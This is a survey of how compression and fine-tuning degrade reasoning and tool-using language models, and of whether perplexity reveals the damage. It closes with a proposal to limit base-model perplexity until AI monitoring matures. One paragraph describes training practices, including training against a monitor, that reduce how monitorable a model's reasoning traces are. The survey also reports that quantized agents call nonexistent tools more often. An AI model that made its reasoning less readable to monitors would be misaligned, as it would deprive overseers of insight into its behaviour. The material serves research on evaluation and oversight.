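Real models did worse than a constant error rate would predict. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but the share of runs without a mistake fell below half within 15 turns. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors a model's history contained, the more it made at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. A modified reasoning model could therefore lose its resistance to earlier mistakes, although the experiment compared different models, not one model before and after modification.

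Length alone need not make a model's reasoning fail. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen small and medium-sized models on chains of simple deductions over random symbols. Most scored at or near 100 percent on chains of up to 64 steps. At 128 steps, all five instruction-tuned models still scored 100 percent, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, had fallen to 70 percent (confidence interval 48 to 86 percent). These steps are about as easy as reasoning steps can be, so the test doesn't show that models can handle long chains of harder ones.

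### Right-to-wrong changes after reasoning training

A test can include accumulated errors by letting the model write its whole trace and marking the final answer. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* did this for nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair made up of a model before and after further training, on about 100 sub-benchmarks with up to 32,768 generated tokens per answer. The researchers count questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, which are the harmful kind of flip also found in compressed models. They count changes from wrong to right separately, because learning one fact does not make up for losing another.

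Some of these changes come from guessing. A model that guesses among k options gets one right for every k − 1 it gets wrong, so its wrong answers show roughly how many of its right ones were luck. With a as accuracy, the correction is

> changes due to chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) · (1 − a_after)

> corrected forgetting = max( right-to-wrong share − changes due to chance, 0 )

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80 to 70 percent, and 10 percent of the answers go from right to wrong. The chance term is 0.2 / 3 · 0.3, or 2 percent, which leaves 8 percent. (The paper says about 6 percent for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

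The correction is also too small for models that know most of the answers. Suppose a model scores 80 percent before and after training and its knowledge has not changed. Under the paper's assumptions, it knows 73.3 percent of the answers and guesses the rest, getting 6.7 percent right by luck. If it guesses afresh the second time, three quarters of those lucky answers, or 5 percent of the total, become wrong. The formula subtracts only 1.3 percent and counts the other 3.7 percent as forgetting, because it uses the model's overall error rate after training, which is 20 percent, while guesses are wrong 75 percent of the time. This matters little for the paper's broad categories, in which forgetting is low under 10 percent and high above 20 percent, but small corrected figures may still mostly reflect guessing.

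Training base models to reason brought large gains in mathematics and logic. Forgetting was generally low, but moderate for knowledge and high for questions about culture. The models included QwQ-32B and several trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was an exception. It showed considerable forgetting in many categories, mainly because it did not follow the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

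When training started from an instruction-tuned model, the results depended on the amount of data. With small sets of reasoning examples, models forgot very little and gained little outside mathematics. With large sets, the OpenThinker models, trained on a broad mixture, had low to moderate forgetting, while the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on programming, had high measured forgetting throughout. Some of the latter was due to answer format. When the options were numbers, the OpenCodeReasoner models gave the number instead of the letter, and a related family put its answers inside Python code. The researchers used a language model as a judge to find such answers, but they caution that the results still depend on the extraction method.

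The October 2025 and ICLR 2026 versions have the same main conclusions. Both evaluate models by their answers, so they don't show whether the reasoning behind a right answer was still sound.

### Which quantized models keep their accuracy

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) was the first broad study of quantized reasoning models. It tested QwQ-32B and six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and programming. The table shows the change in average accuracy for the four distilled Qwen models. In the last column, the activations (the values a model computes as it runs) and the cache of intermediate results are quantized too.

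| Model size | Original accuracy (%) | 4-bit weights (AWQ) | 3-bit weights (AWQ) | 4-bit throughout (FlatQuant) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 48.7 | −1.4 | −16.6 | −10.3 |
| 7B | 63.3 | −1.1 | −6.8 | −10.4 |
| 14B | 71.9 | −1.9 | −5.3 | −4.5 |
| 32B | 74.5 | −0.8 | −3.2 | −2.3 |

With 8 bits throughout, the best method lost less than 1 point at every size. The researchers also describe 4-bit weights as nearly lossless, with a drop of at most 1 percent. That is slightly generous, since the table shows losses of up to 1.9 points. The number of bits alone doesn't predict the result. When Liu and colleagues stored only the 7B model's cache in 4 bits, one method lowered the model's average by 1.7 points, while another lowered it from 63.3 to 6.3 percent because it could not handle some extreme values in the model.

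Quantization reduced accuracy more on harder problems. With 3-bit AWQ, the 7B model lost 2.4 points on GSM8K's school problems, 4.8 on MATH-500, which mixes easy and hard problems, and 15.0 on AIME-120, a set of 120 competition problems. With 4 bits throughout, the 32B model lost 0.0, 1.4 and 4.2 points on the same benchmarks, though the AIME-120 drop is only five problems. Harder problems also take longer traces, so these results can't show whether the larger drops come from difficulty itself or from errors that accumulate over the trace.

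Quantization hurt QwQ-32B, which learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, more than it hurt the distilled model of the same size. At 3 bits, QwQ-32B lost 15.0 points on AIME-120 and the distilled model lost 10.0. This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general because it comes from only one such model.

### Whether compressed models write longer traces

Liu and colleagues state in their summary that quantized models don't write longer outputs, but Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) report traces up to 4.5 times as long in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*. The results mostly agree if one separates mild from severe quantization. Both groups found that length stayed close to the original with 8 bits throughout or 4-bit weights, and that outputs were longer with 3-bit weights or 4 bits throughout, especially in the smallest model.

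Even under severe quantization, the models differ a great deal. The table gives averages over five benchmarks from Lotfi and colleagues.

| Model | Method | Accuracy before and after (%) | Thousands of tokens before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B | AWQ, 3-bit | 48.5 → 29.0 | 11.2 → 28.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | GPTQ, 3-bit | 48.5 → 37.8 | 11.2 → 15.0 |
| Qwen 7B | FlatQuant, 4-bit throughout | 63.5 → 51.4 | 9.0 → 14.0 |
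| Llama 8B | GPTQ, 3-bit | 61.3 → 49.7 | 9.6 → 12.7 |
| Llama 8B | AWQ, 3-bit | 61.3 → 46.8 | 9.6 → 10.1 |
| Qwen 14B | GPTQ, 3-bit | 70.7 → 65.5 | 8.5 → 8.3 |
| QwQ-32B | AWQ, 3-bit | 79.0 → 72.9 | 9.9 → 10.5 |

Across 28 combinations of model and method, larger accuracy losses tended to accompany longer traces (rank correlation of magnitude 0.73). But trace length is still an unreliable sign of accuracy loss. The Llama model lost 14.5 points with AWQ while its traces grew by only 5 percent, and Qwen 14B lost 5.2 points while its traces became slightly shorter.

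*STEPQuant* (2026), which studies models that keep a running summary of what they have read, reports an extreme case. When a uniform method stored that summary at 4-bit precision, a Kimi model averaged 63,400 tokens per AIME problem, close to the limit of 65,536, and got almost none right. A method that saves bits more selectively kept both length and accuracy close to the original model's.

To see what the longer traces contain, Lotfi and colleagues sorted the errors Qwen 1.5B made on MATH-500. They used GPT-5 as the judge, after checking it against human labels. They call an error "overthinking" when the model reaches the right solution in its trace but doesn't give it as the final answer. The original model made 72 errors, 19 of them from overthinking. With 3-bit AWQ it made 265, 139 of them from overthinking. Overthinking accounts for 120 of the 193 additional errors, and the other 73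 are mostly failures of logic, arithmetic or format.

The researchers then compared the two models' next-token probabilities after the same text. KL divergence was highest at words that open a new line of thought, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and lowest at mathematical and formatting tokens. It also rose with the original model's uncertainty, with a rank correlation of 0.92. When a model is about as likely to question its reasoning as to continue it, a small change in the probabilities can lead it to question.

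A simple intervention supports this account. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the scores of 50 hesitation words cut the 3-bit model's errors from 265 to 194, and its overthinking errors from 139 to 58. Penalising random words had almost no effect. But the original model made only 72 errors, so quantization had damaged more than the ability to settle on an answer. The same penalty also shortened the original models' traces by 6 to 10 percent, so quantization worsened an existing tendency.

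### Pruned models that do not stop

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, found a similar failure after pruning. They tested pruned versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500 problems that the original model had solved, allowing up to 16,384 tokens per problem. In a separate test, the pruned models read the original's correct traces. The last column gives the probability they assigned to the end-of-reasoning marker at the point where the original stopped reasoning.

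| Sparsity | Right (%) | Never finished (%) | Finished but wrong (%) | Probability of stopping in the original's trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 91.7 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.996 |
| 60% | 77.8 | 16.8 | 5.4 | 0.924 |

Nearly all the additional failures at 60 percent sparsity were traces that never ended. The model still predicted the end of the trace when the tester brought it to the point where it should stop. At 70 percent sparsity, the probability it gave to stopping there fell to 0.040, so severe pruning damages this ability too. When the model with 60 percent sparsity generated the trace on its own, it repeated itself. On AIME problems, the researchers let each version continue from a point where the trace already contained enough to identify the answer. After a paragraph that mostly repeated an earlier one, the original model wrote another such paragraph 3 percent of the time,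 and the version with 60 percent sparsity did so 33 percent of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that much of the damage comes from the model failing to stop, and they improve accuracy by adjusting its internal state towards stopping. Two of their results limit that conclusion. At 60 percent sparsity, their rules detected the right answer in only 41 percent of unfinished traces. On AIME at 50 percent sparsity, quadrupling the token limit cut the share of unfinished traces from 42.5 to 12.5 percent but left accuracy nearly unchanged, because the additional traces that finished seldom had the right answer.

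Pruning can also lengthen traces that do end. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), a pruned model's average trace grew by 15.5 percent on MATH-500 and 24.8 percent on AIME, and doubled on GSM8K, from 386 to 799 tokens. The model finished almost all of the GSM8K problems and its accuracy there fell by only 1.9 points, compared with 14.0 on AIME, so testing only accuracy on easy problems would not have revealed that the traces had doubled in length.

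How unfinished traces are scored can change a model's result considerably. Nguyen and colleagues count them as wrong, while *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* excluded two gpt-oss-20b runs that had reached the length limit and reported a score of 100 percent on the rest.

### Traces that vanish or stop mattering

Fine-tuning can remove the trace altogether. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) trained four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate reasoning. Every 100 training steps, they tested the models on chemistry, mathematics and programming and recorded whether the trace in each response was complete, empty, unfinished or missing.

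The share of valid traces often fell sharply while the models kept giving plausible answers. In several settings, accuracy stayed high among the responses that still had a valid trace. Twist and colleagues infer that the models could still reason but had stopped, although the responses that kept a trace may have been to easier questions. Training loss is misleading here because the training examples leave out the reasoning, so a model lowers its loss by learning to leave it out too. When the researchers calculated the loss without the part of each example where the reasoning should have been, the models kept many more of their traces.

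A complete trace may still have little to do with the answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and they usually test this by altering the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on common-sense or medical questions generally made its answers less sensitive to changes in the trace, while GPT-4 was hardly affected. The paper interprets this as a decline in faithfulness. That interpretation is doubtful where the change was only a paraphrase, because a model that relies on the meaning of its reasoning should give the same answer after a rewording.

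The tests also give conflicting results. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trained models to score better on one measure of faithfulness and then applied the others. Training on a test that inserts mistakes into the trace raised the score on that test by 0.036 but lowered the score on a paraphrasing test by 0.019. Whether a modification appears to raise or lower faithfulness could therefore depend on which test is used.

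Monitorability, a related property, is how well a reader of the trace can tell what the model is doing. Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, list three kinds of training that can reduce it: shortening traces, training against a monitor, and training on certain synthetic documents. They took three models whose traces had been deliberately degraded and trained them to make trace and output more informative about each other, which restored most or all of the lost monitorability. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses a sound design for such comparisons, with the same three monitors and twelve tasks before and after training, so that a change in the monitor can't be mistaken for a change in the model.

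It is largely unknown how faithful a reasoning model's traces remain after quantization. Few studies measure faithfulness before and after compression, and the work on compressed reasoning models concentrates on accuracy, length and stopping. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) tracks the faithfulness of explanations as it removes up to 16 attention layers from five models, but its measures concern which parts of the input drive a prediction, not long reasoning traces. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) hypothesizes that quantization may harm the wording of a model's explanations more than their faithfulness.

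### Perplexity on reasoning traces

A tester could measure perplexity on reasoning traces instead of encyclopedia articles. The test would then at least cover the kind of text the model writes, though what it measures would depend on where the traces come from.

Traces from the original model are the best choice for measuring retention, for the same reason as an original assistant's own replies. But with these traces, the modified model always continues from reasoning that worked. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the probability of stopping fell from 0.996 to 0.924, which raises the loss on the stopping token by about 0.075 nats. In a trace of 4,000 tokens, that adds only 0.00002 nats to the average loss, yet the share of traces that never finished more than quadrupled. Other tokens would also raise the average, but it doesn't show which tokens matter.

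When the traces come from another model or a person, the loss also reflects differences in style. A model trained to reason more briefly would have a higher loss on long-winded traces even if it solved problems as well as before.

Perplexity measured on the modified model's own traces can improve when the traces get worse, because repetition is easy to predict. Suppose a sound trace has 2,000 tokens and an average loss of 0.5 nats, for a perplexity of 1.65. If the modified model writes the same 2,000 tokens and then repeats itself for 14,000 more at 0.02 nats each, the average loss falls to 0.08 nats and the perplexity to 1.08.

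A better-designed score can detect some of what the average misses. At points where the original model had reconsidered its approach, Nguyen and colleagues compared the log-probability of two continuations, one that repeated the previous paragraph and one that moved on. Over the first 32 tokens, the original 7B model gave the repetition a log-probability 15.3 nats lower than the alternative. The gap shrank to 9.6 nats at 60 percent sparsity and 5.0 at 70 percent. Because the tester still supplies all the text, including the mistake that the model might make, this method works only for failures that the tester has thought of in advance.

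A tester also can't tell from a trace's predictability whether the model uses the trace. Two versions of a model could give every token of a trace the same probability, even though one relies on the trace for its answer and the other would give the same answer whatever the trace contained. To tell them apart, the tester has to change the trace and check whether each version's answer changes.

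## Tool-using agents

When a model calls a tool, a program runs the call and adds the result to the context before the model continues, so an agent's trace contains text that the model did not write. Perplexity on ordinary text does not measure how well the model makes these calls or uses their results. Researchers ran into this limit in one of the first attempts to check what a tool-using model had retained.

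### Toolformer's perplexity check

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained the base model GPT-J to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. They used loss to build the training data. GPT-J proposed tool calls at many points in a collection of web text called CCNet. The researchers ran the calls and kept those whose results made the next words easier to predict:

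> loss without the result − loss with the result ≥ threshold

They then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with these calls inserted. They also fine-tuned a second copy on the text alone, to separate the effect of the calls from that of the text.

| Model | Perplexity on WikiText | Perplexity on CCNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | 9.9 | 10.6 |
| Fine-tuned on text without calls | 10.3 | 10.5 |
| Fine-tuned on text with calls | 10.3 | 10.5 |

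The two fine-tuned models have the same perplexity, so learning to call tools did no measurable damage to language modelling. But the researchers ran this test with tool calls disabled, by setting the probability of the token that opens a call to zero. With calls enabled, they would have had to calculate the probability of each word by summing over every call the model might have made before it, and there are far too many. The test was a reasonable check that the model had kept its language modelling ability, but it could not show whether the model had learned to use tools.

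When Schick and colleagues tested the model on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, it scored 14.8 percent with tool calls disabled and 40.4 percent with them enabled. How often it used a tool depended on the rule for picking tokens. When it opened a call only if that was the most probable next token, it used a tool on 8.5 percent of the questions in one general-knowledge test and answered 19.3 percent correctly. When the opening token only had to be among the ten most probable, it used a tool on every question and answered 26.3 percent correctly. Both runs used the same weights, so the model's perplexity was the same in each.

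The perplexity check also missed a loss outside tool use. GPT-J answered 8.2 percent of a set of Arabic questions correctly before fine-tuning, 4.6 percent after fine-tuning on the plain text, and 3.1 percent after fine-tuning on the text with calls (again disabled during testing). Its perplexity on web text improved slightly after fine-tuning.

### What an agent must retain

AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for agents that manage industrial equipment, includes a question about which failures the available sensors can detect in a cooling unit called Chiller 6. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues, 2026) describes the reference plan of four tool calls. The agent looks up the unit's identification number, lists its sensors, retrieves its known failure modes, and uses a fourth tool to find which sensors can detect which failures.

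To carry out this plan, the agent has to choose the right tools, two of which have very similar names (get_failure_modes and get_failure_mode_sensor_mapping). It has to write arguments with the field names and format the program expects. It also has to read the results, because the second call needs the number returned by the first. It should stop once it has the answer. It should not attempt a repair when the user asked only for an analysis, and it should still refuse harmful requests.

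A modification may damage one of these abilities but not the others, so it helps to score them separately. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) does this for models that control household devices. It compares pruned and unpruned models on each component of an action and on whole tasks, where a task counts as correct only if the complete set of actions is right. The second score is much stricter. For example, if an action has four components and a model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole action right only 81 percent of the time.

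### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose that a task fails whenever one step fails, and that each of its n steps succeeds independently with probability p. Then

> chance of completing the task = pⁿ

In a 50-step task, lowering the reliability of each step from 99 to 98 percent cuts the chance of success from 60.5 to 36.4 percent. The average loss may barely change if only a few tokens in each step decide whether the step succeeds.

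Real steps are not independent, so the completion rate can be higher or lower than the formula implies. Errors tend to cluster in hard tasks. If an agent gets every step right in half of its tasks and 98 percent of the steps right in the other half, its average reliability is still 99 percent, but it completes 68.2 percent of the tasks instead of 60.5. But one error can also lead to more, as in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues. Steps also differ in importance. Deleting the wrong file can make the whole task fail, while a pointless search wastes only a little time.

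The formula also doesn't account for agents correcting their errors. A badly formed call often produces an error message, and the model can try again. If an agent repairs nine of every ten errors, doubling the error rate from 1 to 2 percent per step raises the rate of unrepaired errors from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, which lowers the chance of completing 50 steps only from 95.1 to 90.5 percent. A modification could therefore double the number of errors with little effect on the final score.

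### Compressed agents

In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025), Dong, Tang and colleagues built the Agent Compression Benchmark (ACBench) because tests of compressed models had concentrated on perplexity and simple language tasks. ACBench covers 15 models and 12 tasks in four areas: tool use, workflow planning, long-text understanding and realistic applications. The compression methods include GPTQ, AWQ, SmoothQuant, magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT.

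The tool-use test, T-Eval, scores separate skills such as planning, retrieving the right tool and reviewing a result. To test realistic applications, the researchers used AgentBoard, in which a model acts over many rounds in a simulated science laboratory, text adventure games, planning puzzles and two sets of tool tasks. AgentBoard records both whether the model completes a task and how far it gets.

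According to the study's summary, 4-bit quantization lowers performance by 1 to 3 percent on tool use and workflows, and by 10 to 15 percent on realistic applications. The detailed results are more mixed. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's average progress over the five AgentBoard environments.

| Version | Tool skills (T-Eval, %) | Progress on realistic tasks (%) | Tool queries completed (of 60) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
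| Original | 70.0 | 26.5 | 11 |
| GPTQ | 71.0 | 24.0 | 9 |
| AWQ | 70.1 | 26.6 | 15 |
| SparseGPT, 50% sparsity | 62.2 | 21.0 | 5 |
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 62.3 | 18.8 | 5 |
| SparseGPT, two of every four weights | 44.6 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Wanda, two of every four weights | 53.1 | 3.9 | 0 |

Both quantized versions kept their T-Eval scores. On the realistic tasks, GPTQ lost about a tenth of the original's progress. AWQ lost nothing on average, doing worse in the science laboratory and the planning puzzles but better in the adventure games and on both sets of tool tasks. For InternLM2.5-7B, average progress rose from 17.0 percent to 17.8 with GPTQ and fell to 16.1 with AWQ. Quantization therefore does not always reduce an agent's performance by 10 to 15 percent.

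The gap between tool skills and realistic tasks is much clearer after pruning. When Wanda removed two of every four weights, Qwen lost 24 percent of its T-Eval score and 85 percent of its progress on AgentBoard. A likely reason is that errors accumulate in AgentBoard, where the model has to continue from the results of its own earlier actions.

Many of the differences are uncertain because the number of tasks is small. AWQ's gain on tool queries, for example, is only four tasks. The original Qwen completed none of the 20 adventure games and none of the 40 tasks in the second tool set, so compression could not lower its success rate there.

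Some of the loss in tool use was a loss of formatting ability. Without compression, InternLM2.5-7B scored 44.3 percent on planning when it wrote its plans as plain text and 73.7 percent when it used JSON, a format that programs can read. After Wanda pruned two of every four weights, the model scored 50.6 percent with plain text and 11.2 percent with JSON. It could still plan but could seldom write the plan in a form that a program would accept, much like the pruned assistant that lost its structured output. Testing only one of the formats would have led to the wrong conclusion about the model's planning.

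Dong and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, scored 43.6 percent on T-Eval against 70.0 for Qwen2.5-7B, and made almost no progress on the planning puzzles (1 percent against 34). They conclude that training on reasoning traces can make a model lose its ability to act. The comparison suggests this but is not a proper before-and-after test, because DeepSeek built its model from the mathematical version of Qwen2.5, not from the assistant used in the comparison.

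The study does not compare perplexity with the agent scores. Perplexity would probably have indicated a problem with the pruned versions, since similar pruning clearly raised it in the financial tests by Ye and colleagues. It is much less certain that perplexity would have distinguished GPTQ from AWQ.

### Failures that the final score hides

Later studies examined what happened during the runs. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) compared agents before and after 4-bit quantization on a benchmark in which a model calls tools to help a simulated user. The main experiment covered two families of open models, two designs in each family and two subject areas, with 456 simulated conversations for each version. The final scores of the original and quantized agents were statistically equivalent.

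Both the original and the quantized agents sometimes called tools that did not exist, but the quantized agents did so about 2.5 times as often. Only 0.18 percent of the quantized agents' calls to invented tools used a name that the original agents had not also used, so quantization amplified an existing weakness. The study attributes the unchanged scores partly to large differences in difficulty between tasks and partly to the agents correcting many of these errors before they could affect the outcome.

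How much this matters depends on the tool. A call to a tool that does not exist fails, but a wrong call to a real one, such as a tool that cancels an order, may be impossible to undo.

A modified agent might also lose the ability to recover from failures. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) made tools fail temporarily and compared how versions of a model recovered. Its main finding was that the comparison could reverse depending on the choice of tasks, the definition of success, or how a program interpreted the model's calls.

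Comparing recovery rates can be misleading if a tester first removes the tasks that each version cannot solve even with working tools. Suppose the original solves 80 of 100 tasks under normal conditions and recovers from a failure in 56 of them, or 70 percent. The quantized version solves only the 50 easiest and recovers in 40, or 80 percent. Its rate is higher only because its tasks were easier. If the original recovers in 45 of those same 50 tasks, it is better at recovering than the quantized version. The study therefore recommends comparing versions on matched tasks and also reporting their results on the full set.

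Different models may fail in different ways. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three models on tool tasks in Polish at precisions from 8 bits down to 2. Tool use broke down at similar precisions in all three models, but in different ways. One of them, Bielik-Minitron-7B, is a pruned and distilled version of another, Bielik-11B. At 8 bits, the larger model solved all six arithmetic tasks that contained a trap in the order of the steps, and the smaller one solved none. Six tasks are very few, and the smaller model had gone through further training as well as pruning.

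Prejzner also lists faults in the test that had affected the first conclusions, including reference answers that were sensitive to rounding and a ban on tool use that was not in the prompt. Such faults can look like damage from compression if one version of the model rounds differently or uses tools more readily.

### Comparing the steps themselves

Two agents can reach the same answer by different routes, with different costs and risks. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) developed a way to compare these routes. They gave eight models the same tasks in 41 languages and recorded which tools each model called and in what order. The choices were Search, Calc, Translate, Summarize and Finish.

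The similarity of two traces A and B is

> similarity = 2M / (|A| + |B|)

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of calls in the traces and M is the number of calls that match. To find the matches, the method takes the longest run of calls that the traces share, then looks for further matches before and after it. Take the traces "Translate, Search, Finish" and "Search, Calc, Finish". Search and Finish match, so M is 2 and the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67.

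That number is hard to interpret without two reference points. The first is how similar a model's runs are when it repeats a task in the same language. The researchers ran every task twice in each language, and even when the model always took the most probable token, the average similarity between the two runs was 0.837 for the four main models. Between languages it was 0.606, or 72 percent of the same-language figure. The ratio for each of the four models was between 71 and 73 percent.

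The other reference point is chance. With only five tools and short traces, runs on unrelated tasks also look alike. The researchers measured this by pairing traces from different tasks and found an average similarity of about 0.56. The corrected figure is

> corrected retention = (between languages − chance) / (same language − chance)

With the averages above, this is (0.606 − 0.561) / (0.837 − 0.561), or 0.16. For the four models, the correction reduces retention from 71–73 percent to 15–18 percent. The corrected figure is sensitive to the chance level because the similarity between languages is so close to it. If the chance level were 0.03 lower, the result would be about 25 percent, and if it were 0.03 higher, about 6 percent.

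Trace length can also distort similarity scores, since shorter traces tend to score higher. When the researchers took the Translate tool away from Gemma 3 27B, measured similarity between languages rose by 0.023 because the model made fewer calls, which shortened its traces. Among traces of similar length, similarity fell by 0.035 to 0.043, which fits the researchers' other evidence that the models handle foreign-language tasks by first translating them into English.

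The model GPT-OSS-120B left no readable trace in 76 percent of its runs, often because it named the right tool in ordinary prose instead of using the required format. Two empty traces match perfectly, so the model initially had some of the highest similarity scores in the study. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised its measured accuracy from 1.7 to 45.4 percent, while its accuracy on readable runs fell from 81 to 74 percent. If fine-tuning had caused such a change of format, a tester could easily have mistaken it for a loss of ability.

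The study changes the language of the request but not the model's weights, so its percentages do not measure forgetting. A tester could adapt the method by running the original model twice and the modified one once on the same tasks, then checking whether the modified model agrees with the original less often than the original agrees with itself. The score would still cover only part of what an agent must retain. It compares tool names and ignores arguments, so a call to Calc with the wrong numbers counts as a match. The researchers also never executed the calls, so the models had no results to read and no failures to recover from.

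A different route is not necessarily worse, either. Among the models that kept to the format, similarity correlated with accuracy at only about 0.38, and the relation reversed in a quarter of the model-benchmark combinations. A low similarity score means that the agent now behaves differently, so the tester still has to check whether it completes its tasks.

### Tool knowledge taught by fine-tuning

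Shemla and colleagues, who describe the Chiller 6 plan, did change the weights, but their test of retention did not examine actions. An agent normally receives a description of every available tool with each request. In AssetOpsBench, these descriptions take up about 2,200 of the 2,400 tokens in the prompt. Shemla and colleagues taught these descriptions to two small assistants, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3-4B, so that the assistants could plan without having them in the prompt. They trained each assistant on 1,741 examples with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that also stores the fixed original weights in fewer bits.

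After training, both models chose tools more accurately without the catalogue than the original Gemma did with it. The researchers scored how closely the tools in a model's plan matched those in the reference plan, from 0 to 1, penalising both missing and unnecessary tools. The original Gemma scored 0 without the catalogue and 0.47 with it. The fine-tuned Gemma scored 0.64 without the catalogue, and the fine-tuned Qwen 0.61. These scores measure written plans for 30 test scenarios. In a small trial of actual execution, the agent completed 7 of 10 tasks.

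To find out what the models had lost, the researchers asked them 100 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, science and common sense. Gemma's accuracy fell from 84 to 67 percent and Qwen's from 75 to 46. Gemma got 21 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly and only 4 right that it had previously missed, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The original Gemma scored 87 percent with its weights stored in 8 bits, so that storage format did not cause the drop. Training fewer added weights raised Gemma's accuracy only slightly, to 69 percent.

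Gemma kept 80 percent of its original accuracy on the general questions and Qwen kept 61 percent, but their final losses on held-out examples of the new task were similar, at 0.331 nats for Gemma and 0.347 for Qwen. Loss on the new task doesn't measure old abilities, and the two values are only roughly comparable because the models use different tokenizers.

The multiple-choice test shows that teaching a model one set of tools can damage its general abilities, but it doesn't measure whether the model can still use a tool outside that set when the prompt describes one, read a result, or stop at the right point. Some of the measured loss may also be apparent forgetting. The models had to reason step by step and reach an answer within 512 tokens, and a model that has just learned to write structured plans might fail to do that even when it knows the answer.

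## The 2026 proposals to limit AI models by base-model perplexity

In the cases so far, testers checked whether perplexity fairly measured what a model had kept after a developer changed it. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how low the perplexity of their base models may go, in order to slow the growth of AI capability. Perplexity would be measured on the base model alone, before any training as an assistant, a reasoning model or an agent. This raises the question of how much finished systems can differ when their base models have the same perplexity.

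### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the proposal on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki describes most AI techniques as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. On that view, a better predictor gives every later technique more intelligence to harness. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already recording perplexity for its own use by 2019, and that since GPT-3.5 it has measured it on company code kept out of its models' training data. Private code suits this test because models can't have been trained on copies from the web.

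Pachocki published the results as losses and described what models could do at each level. The table follows the summary in 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, and adds the perplexities.

| Base loss (nats) | Perplexity | Model or stage | Associated abilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
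| below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Later models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | Later models | Solutions to long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Not yet reached | New abilities that nobody can yet test for |

The improvement in prediction looks small compared with the improvement in ability. As the loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the geometric mean probability the model gives the correct token rises only from 37 to 47 percent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Anyone choosing a limit for the next stage has the same difficulty predicting abilities from loss.

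Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone, such as a new generation of tools for monitoring written reasoning. The urgency comes from Pachocki's forecast that a burst of breakthroughs in pretraining research could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

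Loss has several advantages for this purpose. One number covers a wide range of abilities, and it keeps falling after models reach the top of a benchmark. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it may indicate abilities that nobody has tested for. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) remarks on how well the measure still tracks perceived performance in real use.

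Base-model perplexity is probably also a better measure of what a model can do than the amount of computation used to train it, which some laws use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trained most of its 2026 models with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms had made computation a poor guide to a model's abilities.

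Pachocki concedes that companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare because they use different test texts, and that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to real tasks. He also concedes that writing out reasoning greatly improves a model's results without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits its held-out test set is small.

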